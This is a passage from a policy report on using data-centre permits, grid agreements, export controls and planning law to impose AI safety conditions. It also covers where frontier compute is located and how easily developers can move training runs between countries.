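The evaluation term came much closer to a safety condition than anything in the Irish, Malaysian or Norwegian rules. But the order set no standard that a model had to meet and no consequence for a bad result. The two departments had to include the terms only where they judged them consistent with national security and their own legal powers, and the terms applied only on federal land.

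On 23 July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order offers federal land for data centres and financial support for large projects, but has no terms on training plans, model evaluations or the theft of weights. Biden's order had set January 2026 as the target for starting construction, so Trump ended the scheme before anyone could see whether developers would keep to such terms.

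Congress could set its own conditions for data centres on federal land. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, proposes in *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* that these data centres be publicly owned, serve public research and not be used for purposes such as weapons research or predictive policing. Biden's order, by contrast, required developers to help the government apply AI to military preparedness.

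Other Democrats want to ban data centres from public land. Representative Maxine Dexter introduced a bill to do so on 11 November 2026, and Representative Rashida Tlaib plans to revive a similar one, according to American Journal News. If either passed, the federal government would lose the sites where it can most easily write safety terms into a contract.

### New York, Pennsylvania and Texas

State governors moved faster than Congress, because they could use existing powers over permits and grid connections.

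| State | Governor's measure (2026) | Sites covered | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Pause on state environmental permits, 14 July | 50 MW or more | After an environmental study, expected to take about a year |
| Pennsylvania | Slower permits for developers that do not accept state standards, 18 August | Over 25 MW | No end date |
| Texas | Freeze on approvals for grid connections, August | Data centres seeking a connection | After a state audit |

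New York was the first state to impose a statewide halt on giant data centers. Maine's legislature had passed one earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support, according to Brookings. New York's pause does not affect developers whose permit applications officials had already accepted as complete. According to *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026), the state is using the pause to study energy, water, air pollution, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, a list that does not include AI models.

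New York's order exempts some data centres by purpose, including those that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's note. Like Norway's priorities, these exemptions depend on what the customers do, so officials learn nothing from them about how a developer tests its models. Governor Kathy Hochul issued the order instead of acting on a bill that the legislature had passed. That bill also dealt with siting, but it had a lower threshold of 20 MW and would have created new electricity and water rates for large data centres (Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*).

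*Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026), an executive order, lets developers sign a consent agreement with the state's environmental agency, promising to meet standards on energy costs, transparency, jobs and the environment. The agency then reviews their applications as they arrive. Developers that do not sign must first obtain local approvals and any water authorisation, and the agency issues them no permits until it has reviewed every application.

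An agency could use the same method for safety terms, because a company that signs an agreement may accept duties that the agency has no power to impose. But the agreement binds the building's developer. According to the order's preamble, most data centres proposed in Pennsylvania have no identified end user, so an AI company may not be involved until long after the state has issued the permits.

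From July 2027, data-centre operators in Pennsylvania must also report each year the site's purpose and the parent company of the entity that runs it "or utilizes at least 50%" of its capacity. It is unclear whether an operator that names its own parent company must also name a large customer. If it must, Pennsylvania would learn more about who uses its data centres than Norway's register shows.

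Texas matters more for AI training. Heffernan cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the state accounts for nearly 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028. Governor Greg Abbott ordered the freeze there, according to *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Nothing reported about the freeze concerns AI models. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. She intends to halt new projects until Texas has new safeguards for residents, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*, which relays a Guardian report. A long halt in Texas could considerably slow the growth of American training capacity without anyone having assessed the safety of any AI model.

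### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia has come closest to dealing with siting and safety in one law. Its plan began in July 2026 as a framework for power, grid connections and water, according to *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Operators would have to put as much electricity into the grid as they use. The government then consulted on draft standards until 9 October, by which time the plan also covered AI development. It would apply to data centres of 30 MW or more and to companies that do large-scale training in Australia, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Those companies would have to meet minimum safety and security standards and report certain incidents to the federal government.

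The OpenAI breach prompted the government to go further. OpenAI did not tell Australia about it until September, when it emailed a general address that staff check only once a day. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator. The regulator could penalise companies that break the safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks.

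These duties do not seem to depend on a building permit. They would apply to AI companies operating in Australia, presumably including those that train their models elsewhere. International Business Times Australia refers to organisations "authorized" to do large-scale training, which could mean a licence, but it describes no procedure for getting one. It is also unclear whether a company that broke the safety rules could lose its data centre's approval or grid connection. The government still has to turn the plan into legislation.

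Albanese wants to attract frontier training and is offering faster, clearer approvals under one national framework. OpenAI is already involved in a very large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, so at least one frontier developer stands to gain from this offer. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people qualified to test the models. Any host without its own AI industry would face the same question.

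The UK's voluntary Data Centre Covenant also offers help to developers that pass its tests, but none of the tests the government has described concerns AI systems. Norwegian ministers have not proposed any AI safety terms for their planned licence either.

### The case for using permits

Supporters of a construction halt point first to the speed of AI development. Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding the technology, and a government can stop construction without first understanding it. Officials can see a building going up, and they can refuse a permit without a new agency and before a developer has spent most of its money.

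*Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, is mostly critical of the bill. But it concedes that a halt of 6 to 12 months might slow development enough to leave the most important choices to the next president, whom the author expects to handle AI better.

The other argument is political. Common Dreams cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities. In the same poll, 79 per cent of voters thought safety was more important than innovation in AI. *Why not take the AI fight to the ground*, also on LessWrong, says a moratorium isn't good policy but would accept parts of one if they strengthened the opposition to AI and gave people worried about AI risk a say in what that opposition demands.

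The alliance might not last, because many people who oppose data centres might be satisfied if developers paid for their own power and moved somewhere else. According to Brookings, opponents worry most about the environment, costs and big technology companies building nearby.

### Whose decision it should be

Some critics think permits leave decisions about AI to the wrong people. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, calls blocking data centres a tempting shortcut and argues that the harder task is democratic oversight of how AI develops. Planning committees and environmental agencies know about noise and wastewater and answer to local people, but a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, most of whom have no vote in that district.

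Biden's order suggests how permitting authorities could leave the evaluation of AI models to specialists. The departments that owned the land would have set the contract terms, while the AI Safety Institute evaluated the models. Australia also plans to leave the tests to an institute. A permitting authority would then only need to check that the developer had an agreement with the specialists, much as planners already take advice from water companies. That could work for a national government with such an institute, but Pennsylvania or Johor would need to rely on someone else's.

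Using specialists doesn't settle who should decide whether AI safety is a condition of building. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would decide. Biden imposed such a condition without Congress, and his successor reversed it the same way.

A government that wanted to slow AI could also officially cite water or power use, because those reasons are popular and legally safer. The blogger Andy Masley argues that people who work on AI safety should not promote the misleading statistics behind much of the opposition to data centres, and says that, as far as he knows, they do not. He thinks the backlash could get more people to take AI seriously but doubts that it would do much for safety by itself. The LessWrong post on the Sanders bill raises the worry that people in the technology industry will come to associate AI safety with environmental campaigns and turn against it.

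A false reason for a limit would probably not work for long, because a developer could meet the stated condition. Some data centres in Johor cool with reclaimed water, so a water limit secretly meant to slow AI might mainly lead to better cooling. If the real reason came out, residents and courts would have grounds to doubt the next water limit, even a necessary one.

The Sanders bill avoids this problem because its findings set out the warnings about AI openly. But an authority that cites AI safety needs the legal power to act on that ground, and most permitting agencies have power only over local effects. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wants debates about individual sites to go beyond local costs and benefits and address the wealth and power of large companies, but he is impatient with talk of superintelligence.

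### Whether a halt would reduce the risk

A halt on construction is a poor match for the risk from AI models. The 20 MW limit in the Sanders bill would stop many sites that only run finished models, while the largest training runs already draw more than 100 MW. The bill would also leave existing data centres running, and a developer could train a dangerous model in one of them.

Frontier developers can also outbid almost everyone else for scarce capacity. A commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that NIMBYism ("not in my back yard"), or opposition to building near one's home, prices poor people out of housing but not rich ones. The commenter expects AI companies to pay more for capacity. If so, smaller customers would run short of computing power first.

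A developer could also move existing machines from inference to training. If it divides its power equally between training, experiments and inference, as Epoch AI estimates for AI as a whole, moving half of its inference capacity would increase training power by 50 per cent. The record size of a single data centre has been doubling every ten months, and at that rate a 50 per cent increase takes about six months. A halt of 6 to 12 months might therefore have little effect on the largest runs, although the company would lose income from the users it stopped serving, and not all of its chips would be connected in a way that suits training.

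A halt of several years would be harder to get around, especially because the Sanders bill also covers upgrades. The sponsors offer the chip export ban as an answer to the objection that other countries would carry on without the United States, but the ban would slow those countries only until they could get comparable chips elsewhere.

Conditions on individual sites fit the risk better. Biden's order called for evaluations only from data centres capable of frontier training, and the evaluations were of the models themselves. But a developer could have avoided the terms by building on private land in Texas.

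## Where frontier training is hosted and how easily it moves

A developer that dislikes one country's terms can also look elsewhere. A country's bargaining power therefore depends on how much training it hosts and on what it would cost developers to leave.

### Where the machines are

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up there and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the US share at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent, but it covered only the large clusters that the researchers could identify, so the two sets of figures can't be compared to show a trend.

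The largest sites are all in the United States. The table lists the three largest running in November 2026 and the five largest planned, using data from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The figures are for IT load.

| Data centre | Running (MW) | Planned (MW) | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,925 | 2028 |
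| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,531 | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | – | – |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | – | 2,263 | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate, New Mexico | – | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | – | 1,632 | 2028 |

New Carlisle alone has more capacity than all the data centres connected to Norway's grid, which total 800 MW. Epoch AI makes these estimates from satellite images, company statements and permits, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The 86 sites it tracks hold about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI could have missed a large foreign site, but it searches for smaller sites abroad than in the United States, so the American lead is probably real. The Huawei data centre that Epoch AI studied at Horinger, in northern China, has about 7 per cent of the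 computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Who runs the sites outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, by Richardson, Yi and colleagues, covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries other than the United States, worth $360 billion in total. The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, one standard question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries. Where it found nothing clear, they searched again by hand, and they checked every entry manually. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment value as a rough measure of computing power.

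| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 per cent of the investment, and about three-quarters of the investment whose operator the researchers could identify. A host that negotiates over a large AI site is therefore usually dealing with an American company. Richardson and colleagues combined the 48 per cent with an industry estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and concluded that the US government could claim jurisdiction over roughly 76 per cent of the total, or up to 80 per cent for AI. With Epoch AI's newer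 figure of 72 per cent in place of the industry estimate, and assuming that American companies run none of China's share, the same method gives about 82 per cent for AI.

These numbers are rough. Asking about "sovereign" projects probably turns up too many government-backed sites and too few ordinary commercial ones. The dataset also predates much of the current building boom, and it records who operates a site but not who rents the machines, which matters a great deal in Johor.

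### Which hosts have frontier training

The American states of Indiana, Tennessee and Texas have the most frontier-scale computing capacity, and frontier developers use it. No public register lists where developers trained each model, and a large site may run many jobs at once.

Johor is the strongest candidate for hosting frontier training outside the United States and China. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026), from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their computing power abroad. For clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is about a third, equivalent to some 1.2 million Nvidia H100s (an AI chip used as the industry's unit of comparison). Of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants, 94 per cent is at three sites in Johor, and most of the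 rest is at an Oracle data centre on Batam. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis in which Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that the developers of six leading Chinese models had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese companies can obtain these chips only by renting or smuggling.

This doesn't prove that the developers trained those models in Johor. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites there, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably TikTok's owner ByteDance. Much of that computing may go into choosing which videos to show people.

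The United Arab Emirates may become a host for frontier training. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE, a 1 GW site for OpenAI, within a planned 5 GW campus. Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025) describes the campus as a source of computing capacity and fast inference for the wider region, so training may not be its main purpose.

Ireland, Singapore, Denmark and the Netherlands seem to host mainly cloud services and inference, as do most data centres in Norway. Digital Realty's plan for its new site in Singapore fits this pattern. These countries have done the most to regulate data centres but host the least frontier training. A single large site could change that quickly.

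### How long a run takes

How large a site must be to matter depends on how long it would take to complete a given training run, here one of 10^26 FLOP. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15 million H100s and needed over 10 GW, or about 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but this estimate assumes 40 per cent of that because chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data.

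A 100 MW site would then hold the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s and deliver 6 × 10^19 FLOP a second. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 days.

| | 100 MW site | 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, using the whole site | 19 days | 2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP, using a third of the site | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP, using the whole site | 193 days | 19 days |

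If the 100 MW also has to power the cooling, each run would take perhaps a fifth longer. The 1 GW column is optimistic because it is harder to keep ten times as many chips busy on one job. A developer with 1 GW would probably train a bigger model rather than finish the same one in two days.

A 100 MW site, which is ordinary by the standards of Johor or Dublin, can host a run of this size. Such a run could begin and end between two routine reports, since Malaysia's operators report to the investment authority every six months and Pennsylvania's will report once a year. A host state that wanted to know about a run before it finished would need advance notice.

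### What it takes to move

A training run is easy to move if the developer has machines elsewhere. Developers regularly save the state of a run so they can restart after a fault. For a model with a trillion weights, the saved state might be 10 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under 15 minutes. The developer would also need a copy of the training data at the new site, but could send it ahead.

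Moving the chips takes longer because workers have to disconnect, ship and reinstall them, and exporting them may need an American licence. Replacing the building and its power supply takes longest. The largest AI sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, but only where power was available. Vantage expects to wait until after 2032 for most of the electricity for its Bridgend site.

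A company with spare capacity in another country could move a training run there within a day, while one without it might need years. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and they have the most alternatives. But spare capacity is rare when demand is this high, so a company would usually have to interrupt other work, such as inference for paying customers, to make room for a displaced run.

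A developer can also split one run across several sites. In the simplest method, each site trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites combine their results after every adjustment to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange might involve 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a one-terabit-per-second connection. If each adjustment takes ten seconds to compute, the machines would spend most of their time waiting. Researchers have therefore developed methods in which each site works alone for, say, 100 adjustments before the sites combine results. The exchange then adds less than 2 per cent to the time, though the model may learn somewhat less from the same amount of computation. Google's technical report on its Gemini models (2023) describes training the largest of them across several data centres.

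Splitting a training run across sites lets a developer use several small ones when no large one is available. It also gives more than one host some control over the run. If one host stopped its part of the work, the developer would lose that share of the computing power but could probably continue with the rest.

There is some evidence of how companies respond to government restrictions. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks for 12 per cent of their projects. The share was 30 per cent in Malaysia, 27 per cent in Ireland and 25 per cent in the Netherlands, where environmental rules were the usual cause. Countries where journalists follow data centres closely will have more reported setbacks, and a setback doesn't mean a project moved abroad. Meta's plan for Zeewolde was cancelled, while Singapore's pause sent some projects across the strait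 to Malaysia.

China offers the clearest case of AI computing moving in response to a restriction. After the United States limited chip exports to China, Chinese companies rented machines abroad. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented sites would provide about 24 per cent of China's computing power by the end of 2026, with three-quarters of that in South-East Asia. Companies moved because they could not get the chips at home at any price, which is a much stronger reason than a duty to report a training run. Even so, most of China's computing power stayed in China.

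### Scarce power and competing hosts

A host can demand roughly as much as a developer would lose by going to the next best site. If no other country can supply 1 GW before 2029, moving may delay the project by several years, and the developer will accept strict conditions to avoid that. But even a minor condition may lead the developer to build in a neighbouring country if it can offer the same connection next month.

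Scarce power raises the loss, which helps explain why Irish developers accepted the duty to build power plants. A safety condition would cost much less than a power plant, so a developer that agreed to build one would probably accept the condition too, unless it objected to the precedent.

Competition between hosts weakens the conditions any one of them can set. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for European AI policy, notes that chip makers are already producing at close to their limit, wherever the chips go. A host that turns chips away therefore does little to reduce the number in use worldwide, as long as someone else has the power to run them. The forecast lists Nordic hydropower, French nuclear power and Iberian solar power as possible foundations for a European build-out, along with large grid connections at old industrial sites in Germany and Poland. Each new site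 gives developers another option. Governments also compete deliberately by offering faster approvals, cheaper energy and, in some cases, exemptions from their own laws.

Hosts could weaken this competition by adopting the same condition. If all the Nordic countries shared a safety condition, for example, a developer that wanted cheap Nordic hydropower could not avoid the condition by choosing a neighbouring country, though it could still go to Texas.

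### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies, describes how bargaining power can shift over the life of an investment. Before a company opens a mine, it can choose among countries. The host government needs its money and expertise, and nobody knows whether the mine will be profitable, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, that risk has gone and the company can't move it. The government can then raise taxes or rewrite the contract, as many oil-producing states did with their concessions in the 1970s. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" because the original terms become obsolete.

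Vernon's argument suggests that a host should get developers to build first and add safety conditions later. His account fits the parts of a data centre that nobody can move, which are the land, the building and the grid connection, and Ireland has already imposed new electrical standards on finished sites. Ireland's generation rule also gives developers more to lose by leaving, such as a 100 MW power plant built next to the servers.

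The chips, however, account for most of the cost of an AI data centre and quickly fall behind newer ones. The combined peak performance of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. A site that kept the same chips would therefore have fallen to 38 per cent of its former share of the world's capacity within a year, and at the same pace would fall to 15 per cent after two. Total capacity for inference by AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

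A data-centre company has to replace its ageing chips every few years, whereas a mine owner does not have to buy the mine again. Each time, the company can choose where to put the new chips. If the host state has raised its demands since the last delivery, the company can leave the old chips there and send the new ones to another country, provided it can find power there. The host's hold over the company is therefore strong just after each delivery and weakens as the next one approaches.

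Many frontier developers are also tenants. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1, in Tennessee, and Anthropic as its user. A tenant has invested much less in the site than its owner. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials raised concerns. A host state that threatened a site's electricity supply would hurt the owner first, and the owner might not control what its tenant trains.

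Vernon's theory therefore holds for the shell of a data centre but only briefly for the chips inside. A host that put a safety condition in the original permit or grid agreement would need to make it apply to every later generation of chips. Under Malaysia's plan to make operators declare imported GPUs, its government would learn when each new generation arrived.

### The cost of delay and the cost of a condition

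A rough calculation shows how much room a host might have to set conditions. OpenAI's Stargate programme has planned about 7 GW for more than $400 billion, or about $57 billion per GW, according to Quartz (2026). If the owner of a 1 GW site had to recover this over five years, the site would need to earn about $11.4 billion a year, or $31 million a day. This ignores interest, running costs and the longer life of the building.

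Suppose the host requires notice of large runs, tests for dangerous capabilities and better security for the weights. If compliance takes 50 specialists at $500,000 a year each, it costs $25 million a year, which is less than one day of the site's capital cost. Even ten times that amount would equal about eight days of capital cost.

Moving the chips to another country would cost the owner about $2.9 billion if they stood idle for three months, more than a hundred times the annual cost of the condition. The owner would also need another building with 1 GW of power ready.

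A host is in a weaker position before construction, when the developer has spent little. If the next best country could connect a site to the grid just as quickly, moving would cost almost nothing. If it took a year longer, the developer would postpone at least $11.4 billion of income. It would also fall behind, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, which means it more than triples in a year. Competing developers would probably fear falling behind more than the delayed income.

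The power to order a pause costs a developer much more than the other conditions. A two-week halt would cost about $440 million if every chip on the site stood idle, and considerably less if the owner switched them to inference. A developer that expected a 5 per cent chance each year of a three-month halt would face an expected cost of about $140 million a year, several times the cost of all the other conditions combined. It might also worry about revealing its plans, or about other countries copying the condition. So a host could probably obtain notice and testing by offering little in return, but would have to offer more for the right to stop a run. It could offer less if it set clear limits on when and for how long it could do so.

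### American export rules

The US government can also set terms for data centres in other countries. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project for which they had chip information, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls the export of these GPUs. By December 2026, BIS had two main instruments, a list of destinations for which exports need a licence and a new control on what foreign data centres do with the chips.

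About 40 countries needed licences for advanced AI chips before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). On 19 November a new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS saw a higher risk there that chips would end up in China. Trade figures give some support for this concern about Malaysia. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

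Companies headquartered in the United States don't need the new licence for those five countries, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The exemption gives Microsoft an advantage over a Malaysian competitor that wants to build the same data centre in Johor. Over time, companies that are also subject to US rules would control more of the host state's computing power.

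The other part of the rule applies in every country. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would take ten years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run in the example above, so the limit covers far more than frontier training. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds together sites whose networks let them work as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its machines between buildings. A host could copy that definition for its own compute threshold.

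The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also restrict the use of chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts to rent installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit, the operator needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, or BIS may restrict their future supplies. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) still allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using their chips "until further notice".

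Suppliers must ask data centres who owns or controls their customers. If an operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Malaysia's trade ministry was still struggling to get this kind of information in November. American suppliers may now collect it for their own government first, although Malaysia could ask operators for the same records. BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

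The United States attaches strict security terms to advanced chips sent to the UAE. Since July 2026 only government agencies and approved companies have been able to receive them there without a licence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The approved American companies include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. G42, an Emirati company, was approved for 270 days, until about April 2027, after which it must become a "U.S. company" or apply again. In late 2025 the United States had let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy computing power equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* reported. Neither government published the detailed terms.

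These terms overlap with one safety condition a host might want, since measures that stop China from obtaining chips or computing power may also make model weights harder to steal. But the published rules do not require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The November rule also removed a control on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but nobody had enforced. It ended a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance as well. Under that scheme, operators would have accepted American inspections, and host governments might have had to give assurances about how the technology would be used, according to Silicon UK's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. A host could have offered safety terms as part of such an assurance, but would now have to negotiate them separately.

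For a host that relies on American chips, this is a serious constraint. Under the Vernon argument, a host regains some power after each investment, but the government that licenses the chips gains more because the host needs new ones every few years. A host is unlikely to lose its supply for requesting notice of a training run. The risk would be greater if it tried to halt an American company's run or demanded details that Washington considered sensitive.

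The November rule may not last in its present form. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law lets BIS regulate computing services provided by foreign companies. BIS had previously advised that such services fell outside its rules. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly and warns that an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses videos or products for users, could become a large loophole.

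ChinaTalk estimates that each 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule blocks would set back the country's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Johor would immediately lose customers. If Chinese developers left and American ones didn't replace them, operators would have empty halls, and the state would find it harder to impose new conditions on the next customers.

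## Whether planning, energy, trade and investment law would allow safety conditions

A developer that accepts a safety condition may still challenge it later, and so may a neighbour or a competitor. A court would then ask which law allowed the authority to impose it. Most of the powers described so far come from laws on land, electricity and water, and judges have long stopped officials from using such powers for other purposes.

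### What English planners may ask for

English planning authorities may grant permission subject to "such conditions as they think fit", but the courts have read this phrase narrowly. In *Newbury* (1981) the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that a condition must have a planning purpose and no ulterior one, must fairly and reasonably relate to the development, and must not be so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have imposed it.

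The UK Supreme Court applied these tests strictly in *R v Resilient Energy Severndale Ltd and Forest of Dean District Council* (2019). A company wanted to build a wind turbine on farmland in Gloucestershire and promised 4 per cent of the turnover to a local fund for 25 years. The council counted the promise in the project's favour and required a community benefit society to carry out the development. A local resident, Mr Wright, sued and won in all three courts. The fund could have paid for almost anything, and a similar one nearby had bought waterproof clothing for young people and a pub meal for a lunch club. Such spending did not affect how the land was used, so the judges regarded the promise as an attempt to buy planning permission. It made no difference that the developer had volunteered the money.

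Lord Denning held in the 1950s that planners may not pursue an ulterior object, "however desirable" it may seem to them. Later judges defined a planning purpose as one that relates to the character of the use of land, not to the particular purpose of a particular occupier. This is a serious obstacle to a safety condition, because a data centre is the same use of land whether its tenant trains a weather model or a model that can write cyberattacks.

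Courts have sometimes upheld planning conditions on who may occupy a building. In *Fawcett Properties*, the House of Lords let a council reserve two green-belt cottages for people who worked in farming, forestry and related industries, because the rule helped keep the district agricultural. Planners may also consider whether a shop near a school will sell fast food. An authority that wanted a safety condition would need a similar link between the AI model and the land. Physical security provides one, since a site that holds valuable model weights may attract intruders. Planners ordinarily consider fences, guards and the distance to the nearest houses.

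National policy cannot create the link where none exists. In the 1970s the Court of Appeal struck down a condition that new homes should go to people on the council's waiting list, but councils now routinely require affordable housing. The Supreme Court explained that a change in policy had made such conditions reasonable, but reasonableness is only the third *Newbury* test. Ministers cannot redefine what counts as a planning matter by issuing a policy statement. When Parliament wanted planners to be able to consider the Welsh language, it amended the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, and it could do the same for AI safety.

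Ministers can also limit the conditions that may be imposed in England. *Part III Control over development* (2024), part of the 1990 Act, allows them to make regulations to ensure that any condition is necessary to make the development acceptable in planning terms, relevant to the development and sufficiently precise.

A negotiated planning agreement can go further than a condition, the Court of Appeal noted in *DB Symmetry Ltd v Swindon Borough Council and another*, as summarised by Estates Gazette. The Supreme Court later confirmed in the same case that a condition cannot make a developer dedicate its access roads to the public, according to the Incorporated Council of Law Reporting's *DB Symmetry Ltd v Swindon BC* (2023). But an agreement still has to relate to the site. In a Scottish case, the Supreme Court rejected agreements that made developers help pay for infrastructure around Aberdeen,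 because the payments were not related to the use of the land they wanted to build on.

### The American tests

In the United States, the main limit on permit conditions comes from the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Nollan* (1987), a case about public access to a beach, the Supreme Court required a permit condition to have an "essential nexus" to the government's interest in how the land is used. In *Dolan* (1994), a case about land for flood control and traffic improvements, it added that the condition must be roughly proportional to the development's impact. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), Justice Barrett gave the example of a planning commission that refuses a building permit unless the owner lets it hold its annual holiday party in her backyard, a condition unrelated to any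 interest in land use.

George Sheetz wanted to put a small prefabricated house on his land in California, and the county charged him $23,420 towards its roads. The fee came from a standard schedule, not an estimate of the traffic his house would cause. The California courts had exempted fees set by legislation from the two Nollan/Dolan requirements, but the US Supreme Court held that legislatures must meet them too. It did not decide whether a fee for a whole class of properties must fit each one as closely as a fee for a single project. When the case went back to California, the Court of Appeal applied the requirements and upheld the fee in July 2025, according to the law firm Manatt's note *Even Under the Nollan/Dolan Test, the Court of Appeal Holds Development Fees*, so a general schedule written in advance can meet them.

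An American court has also accepted a condition about the occupier's work. Marin County, north of San Francisco, required owners who built homes on coastal farmland to record a covenant that they would be engaged in agriculture, and California's Court of Appeal upheld this (Bond Case Briefs, *Benedetti v. County of Marin*, 2025). The reasoning is close to that in *Fawcett Properties*, since the county's interest was in keeping the land in farming.

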